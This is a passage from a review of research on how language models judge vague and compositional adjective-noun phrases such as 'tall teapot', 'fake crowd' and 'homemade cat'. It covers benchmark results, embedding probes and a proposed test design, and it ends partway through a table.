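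The ten words produced only five different median answers. The model set innovation at 50% of the team's time when the instruction used "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" or "mildly", and at 70% when it used "drastically" or "dramatically". "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", and Tabach suggests the word may have worked as a call for restraint. The study didn't test an instruction without an intensity word, so 50% could be the model's usual response to any request for an increase.

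When the prompt stated the current share, that share mattered more than the word. From a start of 0% or 5%, strong words led to a share about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones did. From 50%, the gap was 5 points, and from 75% all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" made the model stop acting, while "drastically" usually made it raise the share to about 91%.

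Some of this is sensible. There is less room for a drastic increase from 75% than from 5%, and the size of the change a word describes can depend on the starting point, much as the threshold for "tall" depends on the comparison class. The study tested one model and had no human baseline. People might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same instruction, so the results don't show that the model's behaviour is wrong.

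### Placing things on a scale

Models do well at a related task in which the prompt gives no numerical standard. In the party game *Wavelength*, one player gives a clue to a hidden position between two opposites, and another guesses the position. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) turned the game into a test with 50 pairs of opposites and two hidden positions for each. For a target of 70 on a scale from 0 (hot) to 100 (cold), one person gave the clue "early winter", and the average human guess was 76.3. The study had 708 participants, and each final clue received 40 guesses.

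Larger models came close to human accuracy. The best model in most families had a correlation of over 0.9 with people's average guesses, even without reasoning step by step. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3. To place "early winter" on the scale, a model needs to know how cold early winter is compared with other weather, so these results are better evidence than MASP's that models can apply their own knowledge to a gradable word. However, the task measures how far along the scale something lies, not where "cold" begins, so a model could put early winter at 76 and still be wrong about whether people would call it cold.

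Models' guesses also varied less than people's. Human guesses for "early winter" might range from 60 to 80, while a model's tended to cluster on a few values. The threshold for "tall" is blurry partly because people differ, so a model with the right average could still fail to reproduce that variation. The researchers tried to improve the guesses by adding a calculation in the style of the Rational Speech Act model, but accuracy improved little. They attribute this to the clustering, because reweighting a distribution changes little when nearly all of it is already on one value.

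The same calculation helped when models had to write the clues. When Qwen3 32B wrote clues directly, people guessing from them missed the target by 15.5 points on average. The error fell to 11.9 when the model instead generated 32 candidates and weighed how a listener would interpret each one. With clues written by people, the error was 9.0.

On a scale from short to long, with a target of 60, one of Qwen3's worse clues was "jeans", which people placed at 84. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", got an average guess of 59. The people who saw "jeans" may have been comparing jeans with other trousers, among which they are long. Someone might likewise place an iPhone further towards "expensive" than a Toyota, by comparing phones with phones and cars with cars. The study discusses this possibility but doesn't vary the comparison class to test it.

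Models order items on a scale more easily than they place them at the right point on it. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024), models up to GPT-4 encoded a good deal of information about which adjectives share a scale and which are stronger, as "hot" is stronger than "warm". That information doesn't determine how many degrees count as hot. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) found a similar gap with political parties, whose positions models could put in order but placed too high on the scale. This may be because writers often say which of two parties goes further without giving a number for either.

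Text does contain heights, however. For numerical attributes like height, *Knowing Which, Not How Much* cites evidence of the opposite pattern, in which ranking two things by the values a model predicts for them works better than asking the model to compare them directly. The gap may therefore matter more for "a conservative party" or "a spicy curry" than for "a tall building".

### Tests that vary the noun

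In a mixed group of shapes, a rectangle can be a big rectangle without being a big shape. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) tests whether models handle this. Each picture shows five to nine coloured shapes, and the model judges a sentence such as "The white rectangle is a big rectangle". The correct answers follow the range rule of Schmidt and colleagues, which puts the threshold a fraction k of the way down from the largest size in the comparison class to the smallest. The value of k varies at random around 0.29 to imitate disagreement between people.

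Suppose a picture has rectangles with areas of 40, 50 and 70 units, and circles of 100, 110 and 120. With k at 0.29, the threshold is 70 − 0.29 × 30 = 61.3 for rectangles and 120 − 0.29 × 80 = 96.8 for all six shapes. The 70-unit rectangle is therefore a big rectangle but not a big shape.

The researchers trained small neural networks on 16,000 examples of each task. The best networks were right about 93% of the time when they had to compare a shape with everything in the picture. When they had to compare it only with the shapes that the noun named, the best network, FiLM, still scored 88%. A network that ignored the noun and compared each shape with the whole picture would have scored about 65% on this second task.

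Two further tests made this success less impressive. A network could score 92% without using a threshold, by calling only the largest member of the class big and only the smallest small. When the researchers stoped asking about the largest and smallest members, FiLM's score fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of its errors involved shapes close to the threshold, so it had probably learned something about thresholds, but not reliably.

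The other test used new combinations of adjective and noun. During training, "big" occurred only with circles and rectangles, and "small" only with squares and triangles. FiLM was right 85% of the time on these pairs and 15% of the time on the reverse pairs, such as "small circle". A score so far below chance means it was applying a consistent but wrong rule. It had apparently learned to answer "true" whenever a circle was large, even when the sentence called the circle small. It could ignore the adjective during training because each noun always appeared with the same one. This is an extreme form of what the recall view predicts, a separate habit for each noun. But these networks were trained only on one narrow task, so their failure is weak evidence about a model trained on billions of sentences.

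*Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that match pictures with short phrases, such as "big apple". For phrases with "big", three of the models chose the right picture 17%, 30% and 35% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Models trained on a child's experience were good at telling sizes apart using the pictures alone, so the weakness seems to be in connecting size words with the pictures. These are not conversational models, and the test didn't vary what the object was compared with.

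The threshold for "many" also depends on the noun. People may need fewer horses than beads before they use the word. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who judged sentences such as "There are many horses in the image" for 1,089 photographs showing between 2 and 100 objects. The number of objects affected the ratings most, but people were also more willing to accept "many" for things that are typically larger in real life.

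LLaVA-OneVision, one of five open models tested that process images and text, reproduced both effects for "many" and "a lot of". The probabilities it gave to these sentences correlated with people's ratings at a little over 0.5. It did not reproduce the human pattern for "few" and "some", and two other models barely distinguished the five expressions. The resemblance to people disappeared when the question no longer mentioned amounts. The study shows that the typical size of the objects a noun names can affect how a model uses a vague word. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the noun, because photographs of horses and beads differ in many other ways.

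### The missing test

There seems to be no published test, with text or images, that changes only the noun or the comparison class and measures where a current model puts the threshold for "tall" or "big". Lipkin and colleagues came closest with text, but they used a model from before 2023 and gave it the averages in the prompt.

Such a test could begin with real nouns and no hints. Researchers would ask each model whether a teapot of a given height is a tall teapot, for a wide range of heights, and do the same for lecterns, giraffes and bonsai trees. People would answer the same yes-or-no questions, which would avoid the mismatch in MASP. The researchers would also ask each model, in a separate conversation, what share of teapots exceed each height. A model's two sets of answers together would show why a threshold is wrong, as in this invented example.

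| | Threshold for "tall teapot" | Estimated share of teapots above it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 cm | 10% | |
| Model A | 27 cm | 10% | a sensible threshold based on the wrong sizes |
| Model B | 27 cm | almost none | the right sizes, but a threshold from somewhere else, such as jugs |

Model A would support the missing-sizes view and Model B the recall view. Asking only for the threshold would make them look the same.

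A second part could adapt Barner and Snedeker's experiment with pimwits and tulvers. The model would receive the heights of the same thirteen objects twice, once with a single invented name for all of them and once with a different name for the four small ones. Since the heights don't change, any difference in the threshold must come from the noun, as it did with the children. The names would have to be new, because "pimwit" has appeared in published papers. Scattering the heights through a story would be better than listing them, because a model given a list may calculate an average or a percentage instead of using the adjective as it normally would.

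*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a model has no intention that could settle what its "tall" is relative to. Stating the comparison class in the question would also avoid this objection, because the argument makes an exception for cases where a model's words depend on a user's earlier prompt.

The picture with three rectangles and three circles would be enough to test a model that processes both images and text. With no training on the task, the model would receive the picture twice and judge whether the largest rectangle is a big rectangle and whether it is a big shape. The correct answers differ, although only the noun changes between the two questions.

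## Whether models reason correctly about unfamiliar combinations

Researchers usually test how models combine adjectives with nouns by asking what follows from a phrase, not by using numbers. For example, they ask whether a small elephant is a small animal or whether a fake crowd is a crowd. A model that only remembers phrases should do worse on those it has rarely or never seen. But a model can also answer correctly about an unseen phrase without combining the two words, if it has learned how the adjective usually behaves and ignores the noun. Models can get high scores on several of the best-known tests this way.

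### What people conclude from a noun

Adjectives usually narrow a noun down. *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) checked how often this holds in ordinary text. It distinguished five relations between an adjective-noun phrase and its noun, which differ in whether a true sentence stays true when someone adds or removes the adjective.

| Relation | Example | After adding the adjective | After removing it |
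|---|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | brown dog | may be false | still true |
| Reverse entailment | possible solution | still true | may be false |
| Equivalence | entire universe | still true | still true |
| Alternation | former senator | false | false |
| Independence | alleged criminal | may be false | may be false |

The researchers took 100 nouns from each of four kinds of text: news, picture captions, online debates and fiction. They paired each noun with the ten adjectives that most often modify it, and inserted each adjective into three sentences where the noun had no modifier. Three people then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely one version of a sentence was to be true if the other was. The researchers dropped nonsensical sentences and those on which all three raters differed, which left 5,560 pairs.

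In the picture captions, the great majority of adjectives narrowed the noun down. In the other texts, people often felt that the adjective added nothing, and this kind of equivalence made up 36% of the relations in the online debates. One reason is that people assume things are typical. They accept that a beach mentioned in a sentence is a sandy beach and that a baby is a little baby. But if a sentence says that someone has control, they reject the claim that the person has little control. This is partly because "little" describes size in "little baby" but means "not much" in "little control". People also assume that whatever a speaker mentions is real and important, so they take an answer to be correct and a problem to be current and huge.

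The rest of the sentence also matters. An attack that "killed at least 12 civilians" must be a deadly attack. About 5% of the pairs fitted none of the five relations. For example, people read that President Bush was travelling to Michigan to make remarks on the economy. They judged it false that he would make remarks on the *Japanese* economy, but agreed that remarks on the Japanese economy would be remarks on the economy. As judgments about sets, these would mean that the Japanese economy is an economy but no economy is Japanese, so people were evidently judging what the writer was likely to mean.

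### Tests that the adjective alone can solve

Pavlick and Callison-Burch used their data to make a test called AddOne. A system reads a sentence, then the same sentence with one more adjective, and decides whether the second follows from the first. The test set has 387 items, all clear cases for the human raters, and another 4,481 items are for training. A program that always answers "doesn't follow" scores about 85%. The best system of the time, a small neural network, scored 87%. Human raters agreed with one another on 93% of the items.

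A much simpler method scored 92%. It always gave the answer that was more common for the adjective in the training data, ignoring the noun and the rest of the sentence. So although the judgments about babies and control depend on the noun, a system can almost match people on AddOne without considering nouns. AddOne is also a poor test of unfamiliar phrases. None of the test phrases occur in its training items, but the researchers deliberately chose common phrases, which probably appear many times in the other text a language model is trained on.

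In another test, the noun makes no difference to the correct answer. *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment* (Bertolini, Weeds and Weir, 2022) introduced PLANE, a set of about 1.9 million items with 312 adjectives and about 7,800 nouns. The items use the three inferences described earlier for red cars and small elephants. A program collected phrases from Wikipedia and found wider categories, such as "vehicle" for "car", in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. It then assigned the correct answers using only the adjective's class and the type of inference.

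The table gives these answers for one phrase from each class, and three models' F1 scores (out of 100) for each class as a whole.

| Phrase | Is it a car / elephant / gun? | Is it a vehicle / animal / weapon? | Is it a red vehicle / small animal / fake weapon? | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base trained on AddOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | yes | yes | yes | 78 | 99 | 36 |
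| small elephant | yes | yes | no | 48 | 41 | 32 |
| fake gun | no | no | yes | 54 | 45 | 26 |

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which had no training on PLANE, received two solved inferences about a phrase and had to complete the third. For example, given that a big car is a good example of a car and a poor example of a big vehicle, the model had to fill the blank in "A big car is a ___ example of a vehicle". When the two solved inferences had the same answer, the models tended to repeat it. Repeating the answer is always right for an intersective adjective such as "red", because all three answers are yes, but for "small" and "fake" it always gives the wrong answer to the last of the three inferences. RoBERTa-large's score of 99 is therefore no evidence that it understood intersective adjectives.

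Training on AddOne did not prepare a model for PLANE. The smaller RoBERTa in the last column mostly answered that nothing could be concluded. This is unsurprising, since the usual answer in AddOne is similar.

BERT did much better after training on PLANE itself. It was right 85% of the time even when the test shared no adjectives, nouns or categories with its training items, and 86% of the time in a version that used only the third inference. But some of this success may have come from spelling. BERT divides uncommon words into pieces, and Bertolini and colleagues found that its accuracy varied with how many test items contained divided words. The pieces also differed between the classes of adjective, so BERT could have predicted the class of an unfamiliar adjective from its pieces rather than its meaning.

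Some of PLANE's answers also conflict with common sense. For example, it treats the claim that a small mouse is a small animal as false. Bertolini and colleagues accept that people might call this true, but they wanted to test what follows from the phrase without any further knowledge, such as how big mice are. For size words, however, the right answer depends on that knowledge. A tall giraffe is a tall animal and a tall mouse is not, yet the rule for subsective adjectives gives the answer "no" for both, so a model that used its knowledge of animal sizes would lose marks. The low scores on PLANE therefore don't show how well a model would judge whether a tall giraffe is a tall animal, and they come from models that were already small for their time. Dhar and colleagues have since used both AddOne and PLANE to compare the answers of newer models with their internal states.

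### Phrases missing from the training text

Partee argued that a fake gun may still be a gun in a stretched sense of the word. People typically say that a fake watch is a watch but that a fake dollar bill is not a dollar bill, so their judgments about "fake" vary with the noun. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, therefore object to tests like PLANE, which count the same answer as correct for every phrase with "fake". They compared models with people on questions such as "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?"

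Their 798 phrases combine 102 nouns with 12 adjectives. Six of the adjectives often mean that the noun does not apply: "fake", "counterfeit", "false", "artificial", "knockoff" and "former". The other six, which include "homemade", "useful" and "illegal", normally do not. Models had probably never seen 180 of the phrases, which never occur in the C4 collection of web text. The researchers called the most frequent quarter of the phrases common.

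The first experiment used 28 phrases, each with two short stories, one in which the thing counts as an instance of the noun and one in which it doesn't. For example, a "fake concert" is a real performance that a political party puts on to disguise a fundraiser in one story, and an event that a band invented for its tax return in the other. The models judged whether the thing counted by choosing from five answers, ranging from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The table shows how often people and four models chose an answer on the intended side of the scale.

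| | Stories where the answer is no | Stories where the answer is yes | Common phrases | Unseen phrases | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 81% | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 68% | 93% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 93% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| Mixtral | 79% | 68% | 80% | 75% | 73% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 68% | 70% | 42% | 59% |

All four are open models trained to follow instructions. Guessing would score 40%. The three newer models came close to people and did about as well on unseen phrases as on common ones, whereas the simplest recall view predicts a clear drop. Llama 2 70B did worse on unseen phrases, but it often answered "unsure", which always counted as wrong. The experiment was small, though. Only six phrases were unseen, and they appeared in 12 stories, so a single answer changes a model's score on them by 8 percentage points.

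The second experiment used all 798 phrases and no stories. People often disagree when they have no context, so a model's answer counted as acceptable if it was within one standard deviation of the average human rating. Qwen 2 72B met this standard for 94.4% of the phrases and Llama 3 70B for 89.2%. Both did slightly better on the 180 unseen phrases, at 96.7% and 91.1%. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provides that the models don't rely on memory of individual phrases.

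This result is weaker evidence that the models considered the noun, because a fixed rule that ignored the noun scored 88.5%. The rule answered "definitely yes" for adjectives like "homemade" and "unsure" for adjectives like "fake". As with AddOne, a system can get most of the score by learning only how each adjective usually behaves.

Ross and colleagues also tested whether analogy could explain the results. Their program imitated the reasoning described earlier for "counterfeit scarf" by finding common phrases with similar adjectives and nouns and averaging people's ratings of them. It scored only 53%, so the researchers suggested that the larger models were doing something more sophisticated. But the program was a crude version of analogy. On adjectives like "useful" it scored 43%, even though "definitely yes" was an acceptable answer for 99% of those phrases. A program that kept the adjective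 and looked only for similar nouns would probably have done much better.

### When the noun overrules the adjective

A phrase is a better test when the adjective's usual behaviour would give the wrong answer. A homemade cake is a cake, but a homemade cat is probably made of wool. When people rated whether a homemade cat is a cat, their answers were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes". Every model except Qwen 2 72B mostly favoured "definitely yes", and Qwen gave too little probability to the answers in between. The models had similar trouble with "homemade bus". These errors look like the result of applying the usual pattern for "homemade".

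Ross and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the full spread of people's answers with a spread from each model. They obtained the model's spread in two ways. In the first, they used the probabilities that the model gave to the five answers. The second was meant to reflect the fact that people picture different things when they read a phrase. Llama 3 70B wrote 12 short stories about each phrase, then judged the phrase separately in each story. The researchers measured the distance between the two spreads with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

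JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i) / M(i)]

P(i) is the share of people who gave answer i, Q(i) is the model's share, and M(i) is the average of the two. The sums run over the five answers. The divergence is 0 if the spreads are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Ross and colleagues treated a divergence below 0.25 as reasonably human-like. Llama 3 70B met this standard for 75.3% of the phrases based on its probabilities, and for 61.4% based on its stories. The standard is fairly lenient. If 60% of people answer "definitely yes", a model that gives that answer a probability of 100% has a divergence of 0.24 and passes, no matter how the other 40% answer.

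The averages show that the difficulty is mostly with adjectives like "fake".

| | Adjectives like "fake" | Adjectives like "homemade" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, from its probabilities | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B, from its stories | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B without instruction training, from its probabilities | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Equal probability for all five answers | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

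For adjectives like "fake", giving all five answers the same probability came closer to people's answers than the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B did, and the version without instruction training came closer than either. The instruction-trained model almost never used "unsure", which Ross and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of training a model to be helpful. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from how the model expresses doubt instead of how it combines words. Nearly all the instruction-trained models were also more confident than people that artificial intelligence is still intelligence. Most answered "definitely yes", whereas people preferred "probably yes". Ross and colleagues also question whether a model's probabilities should match the shares of people who give each answer, since one person's uncertainty differs from disagreement in a group.

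Using stories gave worse results overall but better ones for "homemade cat". Llama 3 70B wrote about knitted and cardboard cats and often judged that they were not really cats, which reduced the divergence from 1.00 to 0.33. For "fake crowd", it wrote one story about people hired to queue for a video game and another about mannequins at a Christmas market, and judged only the first to be a crowd. So the model had the information it needed to see how the noun affects the answer, but did not use it when asked directly.

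With other phrases, the stories were too similar or relied on a wrong reading of the phrase. All 12 stories about a "fake concert" had essentially the same plot. The model interpreted a "counterfeit attack" as an attack that used counterfeit websites, and set every story about a "false market" in a physical marketplace. Generating the stories took about 400 hours of computing on specialised chips, so the researchers tried the method on only one model.

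Ross and colleagues found that a phrase's frequency had no significant effect on how far either method's answers diverged from people's, after accounting for the type of adjective and people's average rating and disagreement. Llama 3 70B had more trouble with phrases on which people disagreed and with phrases whose adjective had an unusual effect. These results fit a model that generalises from adjectives better than they fit one that stores phrases. The study did not test size words, although its prompts included a solved example in which a short basketball player is "probably" still tall.

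### Properties that neither word has

A learned habit of interpreting an adjective is little help with emergent properties, which are typical of a combination but not of its parts. For example, an apple on a toothpick is unstable. People find such properties easily. In *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination* (Springer and Murphy, 1992), participants found it easier to confirm that peeled apples are white than that they are round, although they could have inferred roundness from "apple" alone.

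*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* tests models on properties of this kind with a dataset called CCPT. Each of its 12,315 items has a phrase, a property and a label for where the property comes from. There are 2,501 emergent properties, such as "white" for a peeled apple, and 1,613 cancelled ones, such as "crisp" for a rotten apple. The remaining 8,201 are inherited from one of the parts, such as "round" for a peeled apple.

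The researchers took the phrases from comparisons in books, news, Wikipedia and online forums, such as "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". Language models suggested and filtered the properties, and people decided on the labels. To avoid familiar expressions, the researchers dropped every phrase that appears in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They then used a large collection of books to calculate how often the two words of each phrase occur together, compared with what chance would predict:

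PMI(w, c) = log₂[P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

P(w, c) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(w) and P(c) are their separate probabilities. The average was −1.03 for CCPT, meaning the pairs occur together about half as often as chance would predict. For two-word phrases in ConceptNet it was 5.78, or about 55 times as often as chance. The calculation left out phrases that never occurred in the books, so CCPT is even more unusual than its average suggests. But a model may still have seen CCPT's phrases in training, because each one came from existing text, often with a clue to the property in the same sentence. Ross and colleagues made a stricter check by looking for phrases that did not occur at all.

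CCPT has three tasks:

- Given a phrase, name an emergent or a cancelled property.
- Given a noun and a property, invent a phrase for which the property is emergent. For "apple" and "rare", "blue apple" is a good answer and "overripe apple" is a bad one.
- Given a phrase and a property, say whether the property is emergent, cancelled, inherited or unrelated.

For the first two tasks, GPT-4o rated how strongly the phrase and each of its parts have the property. The emergence score is the phrase's rating minus the higher of its parts' ratings, or zero if the result is negative. If "rare" gets 90 for "blue apple", 10 for "apple" and 30 for "blue", the score is 90 − 30 = 60. For cancelled properties, the subtraction is reversed. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.85 in a check of 300 pairs.

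| | Name an emergent property | Name a cancelled property | Invent a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Answers in the dataset | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

People did better than every model at naming emergent properties and inventing phrases, but three models beat them at naming cancelled properties. Inventing phrases was the hardest task for all the models, partly because they tended to choose a modifier that already has the property. "Burned banknote" would be a bad answer for "useless", for example, since most burned things are useless.

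On this task o1 scored 32.6 and no other model scored more than 24.5, so o1 closed 60% of the gap between the next-best models and people. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't by itself explain the lead, because o1-mini does that too and scored much lower.

The human scores are only a rough guide because they come from five students, with one to three completing each test sheet, and the researchers reported the best result. But using GPT-4o as the judge did not produce the gap. When two people rated the answers to 30 items instead, GPT-4o scored 20.4 for its invented phrases and the students scored 39.0.

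Models could often produce a better phrase with more attempts. When only the best of five answers counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 38.9 and o1's to 49.7, both above the students' 38.0. Some of this increase is inevitable, because the highest of five imperfect ratings will tend to be too high. But a method that produced only one final answer also helped. The model first gathered concepts related to the given words, then concepts related to those, and discarded the irrelevant ones. With ConceptNet as the source of related concepts, this raised GPT-4o's score for inventing phrases from 20.4 to 26.9 and its score for naming cancelled properties from 55.5 to 63.3. As with Llama's stories about homemade cats, the model did better when relevant knowledge was gathered before it answered.

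The third task shows that a model can recognise a property without identifying where it comes from. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a phrase had the property 82.6% of the time, but it chose the right one of the four labels only 56.4% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It called 60% of the inherited properties emergent, which is like thinking a green apple is healthy because of the combination, when apples in general are healthy. The boundary isn't always clear to people either, as the raters who rechecked a sample of the labels scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

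These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model can do at the end of 2026. The o1 model came out seven months after the version of GPT-4o in the table and scored 12 points higher at inventing phrases. Further progress at even a fraction of that rate would have put models ahead of the students.

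## Whether a model's internal states combine the two meanings

A model that answers correctly about a fake crowd may have combined "fake" with "crowd", or it may have learned the usual effect of "fake" and ignored the noun. Its internal states can help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that combines the meanings should have states that depend on both words together. Researchers combined word vectors well before today's models existed, and their formulas show what such a combination could look like.

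### Adding, multiplying and matrices

In 2008 and 2010, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata compared ways of calculating a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words. If a is the adjective's vector, n the noun's and p the phrase's, the two simplest are:

p = a + n

p = a ⊙ n, which means pᵢ = aᵢ × nᵢ for each position i

Multiplying word vectors works somewhat like intersection, as *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) explains. If one word has a zero for some feature, the phrase does too. According to *Domain and Function* (2013), multiplication did best in Mitchell and Lapata's 2010 comparison of seven composition methods. But both addition and multiplication ignore word order, so "house boat" and "boat house" get the same vector.

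Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed in 2010 that a noun is a vector but an adjective is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another:

p = An, which means pᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × nⱼ

If a matrix represents "tall" and multiplies the noun's vector, each number in the phrase's vector can depend on every number in the noun's. To estimate this matrix, researchers first treated phrases such as "tall building" as single words and gave each a vector based on the contexts where it occurs. They then used linear regression, as *Multi-Step Regression Learning for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2013) describes, to find the one matrix that best turns the noun vectors, such as those for "building" and "tree", into the vectors for "tall building" and "tall tree". They could then apply the same matrix to "lectern", even if nobody had written "tall lectern".

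A simplified example shows which of these operations lets "tall" act differently on "man" and "building". Suppose a noun's vector has only two numbers, the average and standard deviation of height. These are 176 and 7 cm for men and, say, 1,000 and 800 cm for buildings. "Tall" should replace the average with a threshold one standard deviation higher, and we choose each operation's numbers to give the right result for men.

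| Operation | What "tall" does to the average | Man | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | adds 7 cm | 183 cm | 1,007 cm |
| Multiplication | multiplies it by 1.04 | 183 cm | 1,040 cm |
| Matrix | adds the noun's own standard deviation | 183 cm | 1,800 cm |

Addition makes the same change to every noun. Multiplication changes every height by the same percentage, so larger things change more. Only the matrix can use the spread of heights, so the same matrix for "tall" gives a sensible threshold for both nouns. Word vectors at the time had no entries for heights, because their numbers came from nearby words. The example therefore shows what a matrix could do if the noun's vector contained the right information, not what Baroni and Zamparelli's matrices did.

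Matrices also have drawbacks. Each adjective needs its own matrix and enough phrases to estimate it from, and *Domain and Function* notes that it isn't clear how to extend the method to longer phrases. A language model doesn't have to use any of these operations. Its layers can combine words in more complicated ways, and researchers have to work out how from the vectors the model produces.

### Skilled surgeons and tall accountants

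The meaning of "skilled" depends on the noun it modifies, while the meaning of "French" does not. In *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested whether the vectors for these adjectives show the same difference. They used BERT and three related models, which read a whole sentence at once. The vector for "skilled" can therefore reflect the noun after it, which is impossible in most chatbots.

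The researchers paired adjectives with professions in sentences such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon", then changed only the profession and measured how far the adjective's vector moved. In all four models, the vectors for words like "French" moved least, followed by those for words like "tall", then "skilled", then "alleged". When the researchers changed Robert's name instead of his profession, the four groups no longer differed.

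This could still happen if a model had stored several versions of "skilled" and selected one, as it might for the two meanings of "bank". Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore trained two linear probes to predict the adjective's final vector. One probe received only the adjective's initial vector, and the other also received the noun's. If the final vector depends on the noun in a regular way, the second probe should predict it better, even for nouns that neither probe was trained on. They trained the probes on Simple English Wikipedia and left out the professions.

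They also tested the probes on 50 invented nouns. A made-up spelling such as "norp" would reach the model as several familiar fragments, so they fed invented vectors directly into the model instead. A separate program generated these after learning what the initial vectors of real nouns are like. The next table shows how much the noun improved the prediction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

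| Model and nouns | "French" type | "tall" type | "skilled" type | "alleged" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence model, professions | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.113 |
| Sentence model, invented nouns | −0.035 | −0.008 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| BERT-large, professions | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| BERT-large, invented nouns | −0.035 | −0.031 | −0.024 | −0.025 |

The sentence model is a small version of RoBERTa with extra training on pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. It is the only one of the four models in which an invented noun still improved the predictions, and only for the "skilled" and "alleged" types of adjective. In the other three models, an invented noun made the predictions worse for every type.

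The effect is slight for "tall", but the test was poorly suited to detecting it. Accountants and plumbers are about equally tall, so "tall" should mean much the same for both, and nobody knows how tall an invented thing usually is. The "tall" group also includes words such as "nervous", "kind" and "foolish". A better test would pair "tall" with nouns for things of very different sizes.

The study also tested Partee's idea that "fake" stretches the meaning of "gun". If models did the same, a noun's vector should vary most across adjectives such as "fake" and "future". But in BERT-large the type of adjective made little difference, and in the sentence model noun vectors varied most across adjectives like "French". Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that stereotypes may be responsible, since people may imagine a communist accountant and a capitalist accountant very differently.

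### Distances in place of sets

Carvalho, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models*, looked for the set relations of formal semantics in embedding models, which turn a whole phrase into a single vector and are common in search engines. Since vectors aren't sets, they assumed that if one set includes another, the corresponding vectors should be close together. They built 44,652 phrases from 122 adjectives and 12 nouns and ran three tests on six embedding models. For comparison, they also tested two older methods, word2vec and GloVe, by averaging the vectors of the words in each phrase.

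The first test requires "Canadian writer" to be closer to both "Canadian" and "writer" than those two words are to each other, because the set of Canadian writers overlaps with both. Three of the six models and both older methods passed for every phrase with one adjective, including phrases with "fake" and "alleged", for which the theory doesn't predict this result. The average of two vectors always lies between them, so a model can pass this test without representing any sets.

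In the second test, "Canadian writer" and "Canadian surgeon" should be more alike than "skilful writer" and "skilful surgeon", because "Canadian" describes the same property in both phrases. The six models scored between 32% and 75% on comparisons of this type, where guessing would give 50%.

Another set of comparisons, which replaced "skilful" with six adjectives including "big" and "old", is more relevant to "tall". Its scores are weak evidence that any model adjusts the adjective to the noun. In three of the newer models, the "Canadian" pair was more alike than the other pair in 82–91% of cases, but word2vec scored 100% even though its vector for "big" never changes. If "big" contributes less to the average than "Canadian" does, the nouns will have more influence, and "big dog" and "big law" will be further apart than the "Canadian" pair.

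The third test requires a phrase to be closer to its adjective than to its noun when the noun may not apply, as with "fake wall". The larger models mostly placed phrases closer to the adjective whatever its type. NV-Embed-v2 did so for 84% of phrases with adjectives like "red" and 83% of those with adjectives like "fake". Carvalho and colleagues write that no model had its highest score on adjectives like "fake" or "alleged", but their table shows that DPR, LaBSE and Specter did, with scores of only 51–57%.

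Their general conclusion still holds, since no model followed the predicted pattern across the tests. They acknowledge that the predictions may be wrong, because distributional models may not need to follow the theory. Distance is a crude substitute for set inclusion, and a model could infer that a fake wall isn't a wall without placing the phrase far from "wall".

### Which thing is blue?

Before a model can combine an adjective with a noun, it has to identify which noun the adjective describes. In "The blue lamp near this hat is lovely", the lamp is blue. In "The blue color of this hat is lovely", the hat is blue, although the words "blue hat" never appear together. Rodriguez, Wang and Pylkkanen (2024), in *Do Neural Language Models Compose Concepts the Way Humans Can?*, followed each sentence with "This blue" and measured the probability the model gave to "hat" as the next word. A model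 was scored as correct if that probability was higher after the sentence with a blue hat. Forty people rated how natural the same continuations were.

| Sentence with a blue hat | People | GPT-2 | GPT-2-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
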